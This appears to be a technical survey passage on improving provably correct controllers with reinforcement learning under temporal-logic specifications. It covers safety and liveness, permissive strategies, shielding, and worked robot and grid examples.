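# Improving a provably correct controller by reinforcement learning under temporal-logic constraints

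## The problem and the concepts it needs

A controller is the part of a system that chooses what to do next, such as the software that steers a warehouse robot or the logic behind a set of traffic lights. For some systems, an engineer can write the required behaviour as a rule in a formal language, such as "never collide" or "return to the charger again and again", and an algorithm can then build a controller that provably obeys the rule. This is called reactive synthesis. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns a controller by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and shifting towards the actions that have earned more. Synthesised controllers are guaranteed to obey the rule, but they are often slow or wasteful because the synthesis algorithm takes only the rule into account. Learned controllers can be efficient, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't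 guarantee that they obey the rule, especially during training.

To their knowledge, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, were the first to ask for both at once when the reward is not known in advance. One of their examples is a self-driving car with fixed requirements to keep to the correct lane, never jump a red light and eventually reach the destination. The car also has to learn preferences, which its designers may not have foreseen. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, ask how efficient a learner can become if everything it does while learning must also be correct. They have in mind a robot exploring an unknown space, where driving slowly makes collisions easy to avoid but wastes time if the space turns out to be empty.

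The problem starts from a model of the system and its surroundings, a rule $\varphi$ (the *specification*), a controller already proved to satisfy $\varphi$ (the *initial controller*), and a reward. The task is to find controllers that obtain more reward than the initial one. Every controller the system runs must satisfy $\varphi$, including any that it runs only to gather data.

### Models and strategies

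The most common model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. Each step also has a reward. A *run* is an infinite sequence of steps, each with nonzero probability, and a *history* is a finite beginning of a run.

The MDP below has only two states but contains most of the subject's difficulties. A robot works at a bench, W. Now and then it should inspect a checkpoint, C, but the door to C is open only half the time.

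| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | work | 1 | W |
| W | check | 0 | C with probability 1/2, otherwise W |
| C | return | 0 | W |

In a *game*, an adversary rather than chance picks some of the moves. Engineers use games when they have no trustworthy probabilities for something, such as the behaviour of other drivers. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, treat MDPs and games as special cases of one model, in which some states belong to the controller, some to the adversary and some to chance. The model is an MDP if no states belong to the adversary, and a game if none belong to chance.

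A *strategy*, which reinforcement learning researchers call a *policy*, is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. A controller is an implemented strategy. The simplest strategies, such as "always work" and "always check", are memoryless, which means they depend only on the current state. "Work K times, then check once, and repeat" needs finite memory, because it uses a counter with K + 1 values. A robot that works once before its first check, twice before its second, three times before its third and so on needs infinite memory, because its counter has no upper limit. Randomness can sometimes replace memory. A robot that checks with probability 1/(K + 1) whenever it is at W needs no counter, and in the long run it earns the same amount per step as the robot that counts to K.

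### Rules about infinite runs

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for rules about runs. It starts from simple facts that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at C", joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators for time: $\Box$ (always), $\Diamond$ (eventually), $\bigcirc$ (at the next step) and $\mathcal{U}$ (until). Some formulas, read aloud:

- $\Box\,\neg \mathit{collision}$: "always, no collision."
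- $\Box\Diamond\, C$: "always, eventually C." At every moment of the run a visit to C still lies ahead, which amounts to visiting C infinitely often. This is the specification for the robot at the bench.
- $\neg \mathit{lab}\;\mathcal{U}\;\mathit{badge}$: "not in the lab until it has a badge." The formula also requires that the robot does get a badge at some point.
- $\Box(\mathit{request} \Leftrightarrow \bigcirc\, \mathit{grant})$: "always, a request now if and only if a grant at the next step."

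Engineers join such pieces with "and". For example, an office robot in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) must visit two offices infinitely often, never be in the conference room while it is occupied, and go to the break room at least once.

Most of what follows depends on the difference between safety and liveness, which Wen and colleagues define precisely. A formula is a *safety* formula if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps, at which point no continuation can repair it. A rule against collisions is an example. A formula is a *liveness* formula if every finite history can be extended into a run that satisfies it. "Visit C infinitely often" is a liveness formula, since a robot that has stayed away from C for a million steps can still satisfy it. The badge formula has both parts, since entering the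 lab too early is a violation that can be detected immediately, while never getting a badge is one that cannot be detected at any finite step. Every LTL formula can be split into a safety part and a liveness part in this way.

In the definition of liveness, "can still be extended" refers to sequences of facts in the abstract, not to what a particular model permits. For example, $\Box\Diamond\, C$ is a liveness formula, but a robot at the bottom of a pit may have no way back to C. So in a given model, even a pure liveness specification can permanently rule out some actions.

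### Surely and almost surely

In an MDP, one strategy can produce many runs. The strategy satisfies a specification *surely* if every possible run satisfies it, and *almost surely* if the runs that satisfy it have total probability one. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) illustrates the difference with a network that loses each message with a fixed probability $p$. A sender who repeats the message until it arrives succeeds almost surely, because the probability of $k$ losses in a row is $p^k$, which tends to zero. The sender does not succeed surely, because in one possible run the network loses every copy.

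The robot is in the same position as the sender. Under "always check", it visits C infinitely often with probability one, but no strategy achieves this surely. Each check finds the door shut with probability 1/2, so under any strategy there is a possible run in which the door is shut at every check and the robot stays at W forever. This run has probability zero if the strategy keeps checking, and $2^{-n}$ if it gives up after $n$ checks. In both cases the run violates the specification, and sure satisfaction allows no violating run, whatever its probability.

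Sure satisfaction in an MDP is equivalent to winning a game against an adversary who controls every chance outcome. Such an adversary would keep the door shut.

For safety specifications the two notions coincide. A violation of a safety rule can be detected after finitely many steps, and every possible finite history has nonzero probability, so a strategy that could break the rule would do so with positive probability. The distinction matters only for specifications with a liveness part. Sure satisfaction is often too strict for these specifications, and would classify the robot's modest task as impossible. Doyen and Guha note that designers typically reserve sure satisfaction for critical requirements.

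*Limit-sure* satisfaction lies between satisfaction "almost surely" and "with some probability". It means that strategies exist with success probabilities arbitrarily close to one. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) explains it with playing cards. Suppose one card is missing from a deck, and a player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing one. The player wins almost surely by waiting until all 51 remaining cards have turned up. If the deck instead contains one duplicate card, the player can only guess the card that has turned up most often. Waiting longer brings the probability of a correct guess closer to one, but it never reaches one. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the player in this game does not know which of several MDPs they are in. In a single known MDP with an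 LTL specification, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide, so if success probabilities can get arbitrarily close to one, some strategy reaches one.

### From the formula to the initial controller

The initial controller usually comes from a standard procedure with four steps.

First, an algorithm translates the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that changes state as it reads a run step by step. For "visit both offices infinitely often", Manganaris and colleagues show an automaton with three states. It moves round a cycle as the robot visits one office and then the other, and a run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton passes through its starting state infinitely often. More complicated formulas need a more general test, the *parity condition*. Each automaton state has a number, and the smallest number that occurs infinitely often must be even. (Some authors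 use the largest number instead.) Every LTL formula has a deterministic automaton of this kind, in which each history leads to exactly one automaton state. For $\Box\Diamond\, C$ it is enough to assign 0 to being at C and 1 to being at W. The smallest number that occurs infinitely often is then 0 if the robot visits C infinitely often, and 1 otherwise.

This step can take a great deal of computation because the automaton can reach a size doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) point out in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* that it often grows very fast in practice. Current tools try not to build all of it. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a synthesis tool for games that alternates between building a piece of the automaton and testing whether that piece already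 determines who wins. It uses a machine-learning model to guide the choice of the next piece. On the benchmark set of the field's 2025 competition, the tool solved significantly more problems than Strix and ltlsynt, the other leading tools.

The second step combines the automaton with the model. Each state of the combined model, called the *product*, pairs a state of the original model with a state of the automaton. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) defines the product for MDPs, with a slightly different type of automaton. Each run of the original model corresponds to exactly one run of the product, at the same cost. The product also records progress through the specification, such as which office is due next. For the robot at the bench, the product has the same two states as the original model, because the automaton only records whether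 the robot is at C, which the model already does.

Third, the algorithm computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which some strategy satisfies the specification. In a game, this means solving a parity game, for which quasi-polynomial algorithms exist. In an MDP, the algorithm uses *end components*, which are sets of states and actions in which a controller can stay forever and reach every state from every other. Under any strategy, the states that the controller visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. Inside an end component, the best achievable probability of meeting the parity condition is either 0 or 1, and it is the same from every state. The algorithm therefore finds the end components where this probability is 1, and then the states from which a strategy reaches one of them with probability one.

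The robot's MDP has a losing end component that consists of only W and the action "work", so the only number that occurs while the robot stays there is 1. This component lies inside a winning one, which contains W, C and all the actions.

For specifications of the form "visit B infinitely often", Chatterjee, Joglekar and Shah (2012), in *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a procedure simple enough to run by hand. To give it something to do, suppose the robot has a further action at W, a shortcut that earns 5 but drops it into an inescapable pit with probability 0.01. The procedure works in rounds:

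1. Find the states from which no path leads to C. Here that is only the pit.
2. Delete them, along with every action that has any chance of leading to them and every state that has no actions left. The pit and the shortcut go. W stays, because "work" and "check" remain.
3. Repeat on what is left, and stop when every remaining state has a path to C.

The second round deletes nothing, so the winning region consists of W and C. On a model with $n$ states and $m$ transitions, the procedure needs at most about $n$ rounds of $m$ operations each, and usually far fewer.

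Finally, the algorithm builds a strategy by choosing, in each remaining state, an action that has some chance of moving one step closer to C. At W that action is "check", so the algorithm returns "always check". To see why this works, let $p$ be the smallest nonzero probability in the model. From any remaining state, the strategy reaches C within $n$ steps with probability at least $p^n$. The run contains infinitely many stretches of $n$ steps, so it reaches C infinitely often with probability one. For general parity conditions, the algorithm repeats this kind of computation a few times and still produces a memoryless strategy on the product. In the original model, this strategy becomes a finite-memory controller that tracks the automaton's state. In the request-and-grant example of Křetínský and colleagues, the memory is a single bit that records whether a request came in at the previous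 step.

The algorithm did not use the reward. It chose "check" at every visit to W because checking leads to C, so the robot it produced does no work.

### Only the support matters

The procedure deleted the shortcut because the chance of falling into the pit was not zero. It never used the value 0.01 and would have done the same at one in a billion. Likewise, the proof for "always check" used only the fact that $p > 0$. In any finite MDP, the set of states from which a strategy can satisfy an LTL specification almost surely depends only on the *support*, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) recalls this as a known result and adds that the set can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, measured after the translation has produced its possibly enormous automaton. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore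 do not affect the answer, which *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues, 2011) gives as one reason to prefer questions about probability one to questions about, say, probability 0.95.

The same goes for checking a particular controller, as long as its memory is finite. A finite-memory controller turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, which has no choices left. The chain eventually enters a group of states it cannot leave, and then visits each of them infinitely often. These groups depend only on the graph of possible transitions. With infinite memory, the exact probabilities can matter. For example, a controller might go to its target only after ever longer runs of lucky outcomes, and whether infinitely many such runs occur can depend on those probabilities.

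This is very helpful for learning. Suppose the door to C is open one time in a thousand instead of one time in two. "Always check" still satisfies the specification almost surely, and so does every strategy of the form "K work steps, then one check". A learner can therefore be quite wrong about the probabilities, as learners are at the start, without putting the specification at risk. It must still be right about the support, because if the door never opens, no strategy reaches C.

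### What the reward adds

There are two usual ways to turn an infinite sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ into one number. The *discounted reward* is $\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_k$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more. The *mean payoff* is the long-run average reward per step,

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r_k ,$$

to which no finite part of the run makes any difference. Since a strategy in an MDP produces many runs, the usual measure of its quality is the expected value of one of these numbers. In games, Wen and colleagues use the lowest value that the adversary can force.

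The mean payoff of "K work steps, then one check" is K/(K + 1.5). Each round earns K. It lasts K + 1 steps if the door is shut and K + 2 if it is open, because the robot then needs a step to return, so the average length is K + 1.5 steps.

| Strategy | Visits C infinitely often, almost surely | Mean payoff | Average steps between visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| always check | yes | 0 | 3 |
| K = 1 | yes | 0.40 | 5 |
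| K = 10 | yes | 0.87 | 23 |
| K = 100 | yes | 0.985 | 203 |
| always work | no | 1 | no visits |

The initial controller gets no reward, while other controllers that are just as correct get almost all the reward available. A larger K always gives more reward, so it is not obvious that a best correct controller exists. The last column shows that the extra reward comes with longer gaps between visits. "Infinitely often" sets no deadline, so the specification treats a visit every 203 steps the same as a visit every 3. Anyone who cares about the difference has to include it in the specification or the reward. Ding and colleagues do the latter in a known MDP. Among all policies that satisfy the formula almost surely, they look for one that minimises the average cost between visits to a chosen place. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) has the same kind of goal for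 surveillance robots. If each step has the same cost, "always check" is already the best controller by that measure.

Discounting further reduces the reward lost to late visits. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all rewards after the first hundred steps together carry less than 0.003% of the total weight, so a robot that puts off its first check until then loses almost no reward.

A larger and better-known literature uses similar vocabulary but aims to learn to satisfy the specification itself. In that literature, an optimal policy is one that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, which is the definition used in *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods. Researchers construct the reward from the formula, and the main obstacle in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) is ensuring that the highest reward corresponds to the highest probability.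 These methods start without a correct controller, and the policies they try during learning may violate the formula. They also do not rank one correct policy above another. In the robot's case, "always check" and K = 100 both satisfy the formula with probability one, so they count as equally good even though "always check" never does any work.

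## Safety specifications: letting the learner choose among all safe actions

When the specification contains only safety rules, each action in a given state of the product is either always acceptable or never acceptable. An algorithm can determine which before the robot starts, and the learner can then choose freely among all the acceptable actions. The bench example is different because the robot may work there at any given moment but must not work forever, so a single step is not enough to judge whether working is right or wrong.

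### Strategies that allow several actions

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) studies game strategies that may allow several actions after the same history, and compares them by the runs they allow. A strategy is *permissive* if it satisfies the specification whichever of its allowed actions the controller takes, and allows every run that any correct memoryless strategy could produce. A *maximally permissive* strategy also allows every run that any correct strategy could produce, however much memory that strategy uses.

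Bernet and colleagues argue that a controller with more options copes better when a fault makes one action temporarily unavailable, and that engineers can add requirements later without starting again. Learning was not the motive for these definitions, but learning from rewards fits the second use well because it also narrows a set of correct options down to a few good ones.

### Removing the states where a violation can be forced

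Take a finite game in which some states belong to the controller and the rest to an adversary, and call a state *bad* if the safety rule is already broken there. Every safety formula can be brought into this form, because its automaton can have an error state that it enters at the moment of the violation. The algorithm of Bernet and colleagues keeps a set $W$, which at first contains every state that is not bad. It then repeats two checks:

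1. If a state in $W$ belongs to the controller and all its moves lead out of $W$, remove it.
2. If a state in $W$ belongs to the adversary and at least one of its moves leads out of $W$, remove it.

The algorithm stops when neither check removes anything. In each remaining state, the maximally permissive strategy allows exactly the moves that stay in $W$.

The first half of the proof shows that every strategy built from these moves is safe. In a run that starts in $W$, the controller always has a move that stays in $W$, since otherwise the first check would have removed the state. The adversary never has a move that leaves $W$, since otherwise the second check would have removed the state. The run therefore stays in $W$ forever and meets no bad state.

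Every safe strategy uses only these moves, because any other move leaves $W$, and from any state outside $W$ the adversary can force a violation. This is true of the bad states, and it follows for the other states by induction on the order in which the algorithm removed them. All moves from a removed state lead to bad or previously removed states if the state belongs to the controller, and at least one does if it belongs to the adversary. In both cases, the adversary can ensure that the run reaches a state from which it can force a violation.

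This argument holds whether or not a safe strategy uses memory or randomness, so every action such a strategy might take is on the list of safe actions.

The states outside $W$ can lie many steps before the violation. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, define a player's *attractor* to a target as the set of states from which the player can force a visit to it. The player never needs more steps to do so than the game has states. The states outside $W$ are the adversary's attractor to the bad states. For a car heading towards a cliff, they include every combination of position and speed at which it is already too late to brake.

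The same algorithm works for an MDP, with chance as the adversary, because sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide for safety rules. The controller may take an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in $W$. As before, only the support of the transition distribution matters, not the exact probabilities.

### A grid worked by hand

A robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on this floor:

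| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | floor | floor | floor |
| Row 2 | floor | ice | floor |
| Row 3 | start | ice | goal |
| Row 4 | floor | hole | floor |

On ice, whatever move the robot attempts, there is a 1% chance that it slides one cell down instead. The specification is "never enter the hole".

The algorithm first removes the icy cell in row 3, because every move from it might end in the hole. It then removes the icy cell in row 2, which doesn't touch the hole, because every move from it might end on the icy cell below. Finally, the middle cell of row 1 loses its downward move but keeps "left" and "right", so the algorithm stops. The nine remaining cells form an arch made up of the left column, the right column and the cell that joins them at the top. A controller is safe if and only if it stays on this arch.

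A synthesised controller might go up and down the left column forever. Suppose each move carries a penalty of 1 until the robot reaches the goal. A learner confined to the arch can explore without falling in, and will eventually find the best safe route, which goes over the top in six moves.

A common alternative is to leave all the moves available and charge a penalty for falling into the hole. If the penalty is 100, going straight across the ice incurs an average total charge of 3, two for the moves and one for the risk, so a learner that optimises well will choose it. Raising the penalty eventually makes the learner go up to the icy cell in row 2, where it has to slide twice to fall in. That route takes four moves and has a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the detour over the top has the lowest average charge only when the penalty exceeds 20,000. A designer would need to know the chance of sliding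 to set the penalty correctly, but not to list the safe moves. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. Higher penalties made the learned controllers safer but did not guarantee safety.

### Why correctness and optimisation separate

Let $G$ be the original model and $\hat{G}$ the model that is left after deleting every move out of $W$. By the two halves of the proof, the strategies of $\hat{G}$ are exactly the safe strategies of $G$. Whatever reward is used, it follows that

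$$\max_{\sigma \text{ safe in } G} \mathrm{value}_G(\sigma) \;=\; \max_{\sigma \text{ in } \hat{G}} \mathrm{value}_{\hat{G}}(\sigma),$$

whenever these maxima exist. The problem on the right has no specification in it. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the learner may explore at random, make mistakes or change its mind without any risk of breaking the rule. In a finite MDP with discounted reward or mean payoff, some memoryless strategy attains the maximum. A best safe controller therefore exists, whereas at the bench a larger K always earned more.

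The initial controller is one of the strategies of $\hat{G}$, so the best strategy there earns at least as much reward. The strategies tried during learning may earn less. For example, a robot that explores the arch at random may do worse for a time than its initial controller, since the list guarantees only that the robot meets the specification.

All this depends on the specification being a safety rule. Bernet and colleagues prove that a game has a maximally permissive strategy only if it is essentially a safety game, in which staying in the winning region is enough to win.

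### The algorithm of Wen, Ehlers and Topcu

Wen and colleagues apply this separation to a game in which a controlled system and its environment take turns. The engineer knows the game and the specification but not the reward, which is a non-negative number that the system finds out only by acting. The value of a strategy is again the lowest discounted reward that the environment can force. The aim is to find, among the strategies that satisfy the specification against every environment, one with the highest value. Their algorithm has four steps:

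1. Compute a permissive strategy, and a maximally permissive one if possible.
2. Build a new game $\hat{G}$ by adding the strategy's memory to the states and deleting every transition that the strategy does not allow. Since every run of $\hat{G}$ satisfies the specification, the winning condition becomes simply "true".
3. Learn a strategy in $\hat{G}$ that maximises the worst-case reward.
4. Translate this strategy back to the original game. Each run of $\hat{G}$ corresponds to exactly one run of the original, so nothing is lost.

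For the third step they use *maximin-Q learning*, a variant of an older method for games between two opponents. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the learner stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes $a$ and plays well afterwards. After each move it shifts the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, on the assumption that the environment will choose its most harmful reply. In a game where the players take turns, the update can be written as

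$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \min_{b}\max_{a'} Q(s_{ab},a')\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ ranges over the environment's replies, $s_{ab}$ is the state after $a$ and $b$, and $a'$ ranges over the actions allowed in that state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. After learning, the learner plays the action with the highest estimate in each state. It can ignore randomised strategies because both players in such a game have deterministic, memoryless optimal strategies.

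The theorem covers specifications of the form $\varphi_0 \wedge \Box\varphi_1$, such as "never collide". The formula $\varphi_0$ restricts the start of the run, and $\varphi_1$ restricts every step but can refer only to facts about the current step and the next. For these specifications, the maximally permissive strategy needs no memory and takes time linear in the number of transitions and in the size of the formula to compute. By the theorem, the strategy returned in step 4 is then the best of all the correct ones. Other safety formulas also have maximally permissive strategies, but computing one can take doubly exponential time. For specifications with a liveness part, the returned strategy is still correct but may not be the best.

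The theorem guarantees that the learner satisfies the specification from its first move, but that its behavior is optimal only in the limit. As is usual for this kind of learning, optimality also requires that the learner keep trying every allowed action in every state and that the step size shrink at a suitable rate.

### The collision-avoidance experiment

In the main test, two robots take turns on an N-by-N grid. The other robot must move to a neighbouring cell on each of its turns, while the controlled robot may also stay where it is. The specification requires that they never share a cell. The controlled robot earns a reward of 1 whenever its move leaves the two diagonally next to each other, but it has to discover this by playing. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

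The fixed point is easy to find by hand here. The algorithm removes only the states in which the robots are side by side on the other robot's turn, because the other robot can then cause a collision. No other states are removed, because on its own turn the controlled robot can always step away at a right angle to a diagonal cell if the robots are side by side, and can stay put otherwise. The maximally permissive strategy therefore allows every move that does not leave the robots side by side. On the 3-by-3 grid, this leaves 72 states in which the controlled robot moves next and 48 in which the other robot does, which matches the total of 120 in Wen and colleagues' table.

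| Grid | States in $\hat{G}$ | Synthesis (seconds) | Learning (seconds) | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 120 | 0.10 | 4.28 | 90,000 |
| 4 by 4 | 432 | 0.21 | 16.35 | 320,000 |
| 5 by 5 | 1,120 | 2.20 | 43.12 | 850,000 |
| 6 by 6 | 2,400 | 19.40 | 88.69 | 1,810,000 |
| 8 by 8 | 7,840 | 30.29 | 305.77 | 6,050,000 |
| 10 by 10 | 19,440 | 300.00 | 771.73 | 15,620,000 |

These times are for a laptop with a 2.4 GHz processor. Learning took about 740 to 810 iterations per state on every grid, so the total number of iterations grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, which is about N⁴.

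The learned strategy is optimal because its values reach an upper bound. A robot that is diagonal to the other after every move earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If it first has to make $k$ moves that earn nothing, it can earn at most $10 \cdot 0.9^k$, which is 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for $k$ from 0 to 3. On the 4-by-4 grid, $k$ is never more than 3, and the learned values converged to exactly these four numbers.

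The test is mild because the reward and the safety rule hardly conflict. Diagonal positions are already safe, and no robot could earn more than 10 even if collisions were allowed. The experiment confirms that the method works, but it doesn't show how much reward is lost by following a safety rule when the highest-reward actions are dangerous. The learner also keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, which is practical only in small models.

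### Deadlines as safety rules

Adding a deadline turns "eventually reach the goal" into a safety rule, such as "reach the goal within 210 minutes", because a violation can be detected at minute 210. *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) uses this fact in *timed games*, where clocks measure continuous time and players choose when to act as well as what to do. The paper shows that if any strategy can meet the deadline, there is a unique most permissive one, which needs no memory. This result requires that the game have a clock that never resets and not allow infinitely many steps in a finite time.

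Unlike Wen and colleagues, they treat the environment as an adversary for the deadline but as random for the cost, so they look for the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those certain to meet the deadline.

In the introductory example, a job begins with a step that takes a random time $t$, uniform between 0 and 100. The controller then chooses how to finish the job, and the whole job must take at most 210.

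| Choice | Longest possible time | Average cost | Allowed when |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 100 | 380 | always |
| action a, at once | 120 | 270 | $t \le 90$ |
| action b, at once | 140 | 160 | $t \le 70$ |

Given only the requirement to meet the deadline, the synthesis tool Uppaal-Tiga returns a controller that always waits, with an average cost of 380. The most permissive strategy allows every option in the last column. Choosing the lowest-cost option each time gives an average cost of $0.7 \cdot 160 + 0.2 \cdot 270 + 0.1 \cdot 380 = 204$.

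David and colleagues find such strategies by simulation. Their method starts with random choices among the allowed options, keeps the lowest-cost runs, shifts the strategy towards the choices made in those runs, and restarts if the strategy stops improving. Three versions of the method reached average costs between 203.7 and 206.3 in this example, each in under 45 seconds. On two larger scheduling problems with a guaranteed deadline, the best learned schedules cost about 2,770 and 6,310, compared with 3,966 and 8,059 for random choices among the same options. The method doesn't estimate how far a learned schedule is from the best possible one.

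### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, turn the list of safe actions into a separate component of the learning loop, called a *shield*. They compute it with the same fixed point, but from an *abstraction* instead of a full model of the system. An abstraction is a coarse finite model that must include everything the real system can do but may leave out details that don't matter to the rule. The work of building the shield therefore depends on the rule and the abstraction, not on the complexity of the rest of the system. The learner can be a neural network. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the method of Wen and colleagues does not support this.

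One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The game built from the rule and the abstraction has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. This threshold follows from the fixed point, so no one has to work it out by hand.

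A shield is as permissive as its abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if a shield blocks an action, then in some system consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. The action may still be safe in the real system, so a coarse abstraction can rule out safe actions and, with them, the best safe controller.

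#### Before or after the learner's choice

If the shield comes before the choice, it gives the learner a list of safe actions and the learner picks one. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions, so any learning algorithm that converges to an optimal strategy in ordinary MDPs also does so here. The algorithm must accept a list of actions that changes from state to state. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this placement *action masking* and notes that building it into a particular algorithm is not trivial.

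If the shield acts after the learner chooses, the learner can propose any action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, and even with a controller that no longer learns. On the icy floor, for example, a robot at the start might propose "right", and the shield might execute "up" instead. For the learner, "right" then has the same effect as "up" in that cell, and the shield and floor together again form an MDP. The convergence argument still holds under two conditions.

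The shield's rule for replacing actions must stay fixed over time. The rule can be random, as long as it uses the same probabilities in the same situation. If the shield replaced "right" with "up" in the first week and with "down" in the second, the same proposal in the same state would have different effects in the two weeks, and the learner would no longer be in an MDP.

The learner must also see the shield's state. In the water tank, whether the valve may close depends on how many seconds ago it opened, so a learner that sees only the water level cannot predict the result of proposing to close the valve. This requirement also applies when the shield comes first. It is easy to meet if the rule concerns only the current state, as with the hole in the floor, because the shield then needs no memory.

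When the shield replaces a proposed action, the learner can be trained on that proposal in two ways. It can give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned, but the final controller may then keep proposing unsafe actions and relying on the shield to correct them. Or it can penalize the proposal, which discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that they stop. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises using the executed action, and not only the proposed one, in the learner's value estimates.

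#### What shielding did in experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the optimal path in a run of about 100 episodes. Learners that proposed a single action or received punishments settled on worse paths, though all the learners were safe. Convergence guarantees apply only in the limit, so details that don't affect the limit can still matter a great deal in a short training run.

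In their simulated driving task, a neural network without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. The conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues adds a Pacman-like maze. The shield for this maze took less than seven seconds to compute, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode on.

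Shielded learners often improve faster because they don't spend training time on failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports the same effect for agents that cannot observe the full state, and only its shielded agents never broke the safety rule. The researchers also tried removing the shield, either all at once after 1,000 episodes or by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents that lost it gradually earned about as much reward as those that kept it, but the safety guarantee ends when the shield is removed.

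### Shielding tools in 2026

The theory has been available for years, but few reinforcement learning researchers use it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a lack of convenient software. They know of only one tool that builds shields for probabilistic environments, their own Tempest. Until recently, its users had to read its output table into their training code themselves. Their new Python library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. It can place a shield before or after the learner's choice. It handles MDPs and games that mix chance with adversaries, and can build shields that tolerate a small stated probability of violation.

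In one demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid patrolled by an adversary. With a shield that tolerated no risk, the agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the adversary well, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

Most of the remaining work is modelling. The user has to write an abstract model of the environment in PRISM, a specialised modelling language, and decide which details the safety rule needs. The user also has to supply a function that maps each observation to a state of that model. This function can be trivial if the model's variables are just the agent's coordinates, but it may have to divide continuous measurements into ranges. TempestPy automates both steps only for MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that Pranger and Könighofer built for the purpose. They plan similar translations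 for a robotics simulator and a library of multi-agent environments. TempestPy also lists every state of the model, which limits it to small models.

Pranger and Könighofer list research prototypes of shields for partially observable environments, for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and for teams of agents. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents shields for continuous states and actions, which robots need.

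A synthesised shield can be a very large table, and an engineer who reads it may learn little about why it blocked an action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with small decision trees that show which actions the shield allows in a situation and why it rejects the others. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, and computing them requires only the information already needed for the shield.

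## Liveness specifications: why no list of allowed actions is enough

The methods for safety specifications rely on a list of allowed actions. Such a list does not work for the robot at the bench, because any list that allows every correct controller also allows the robot to work forever.

### Every finite delay is correct, endless delay is not

Wen and colleagues' smallest example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and no adversary. At $s_0$ the controller can stay or move to $s_1$, where a fact $b_2$ holds. The specification is $\Diamond\, b_2$, "eventually $b_2$". Both actions at $s_0$ give a reward of 10, and the only action at $s_1$ gives a reward of 0.

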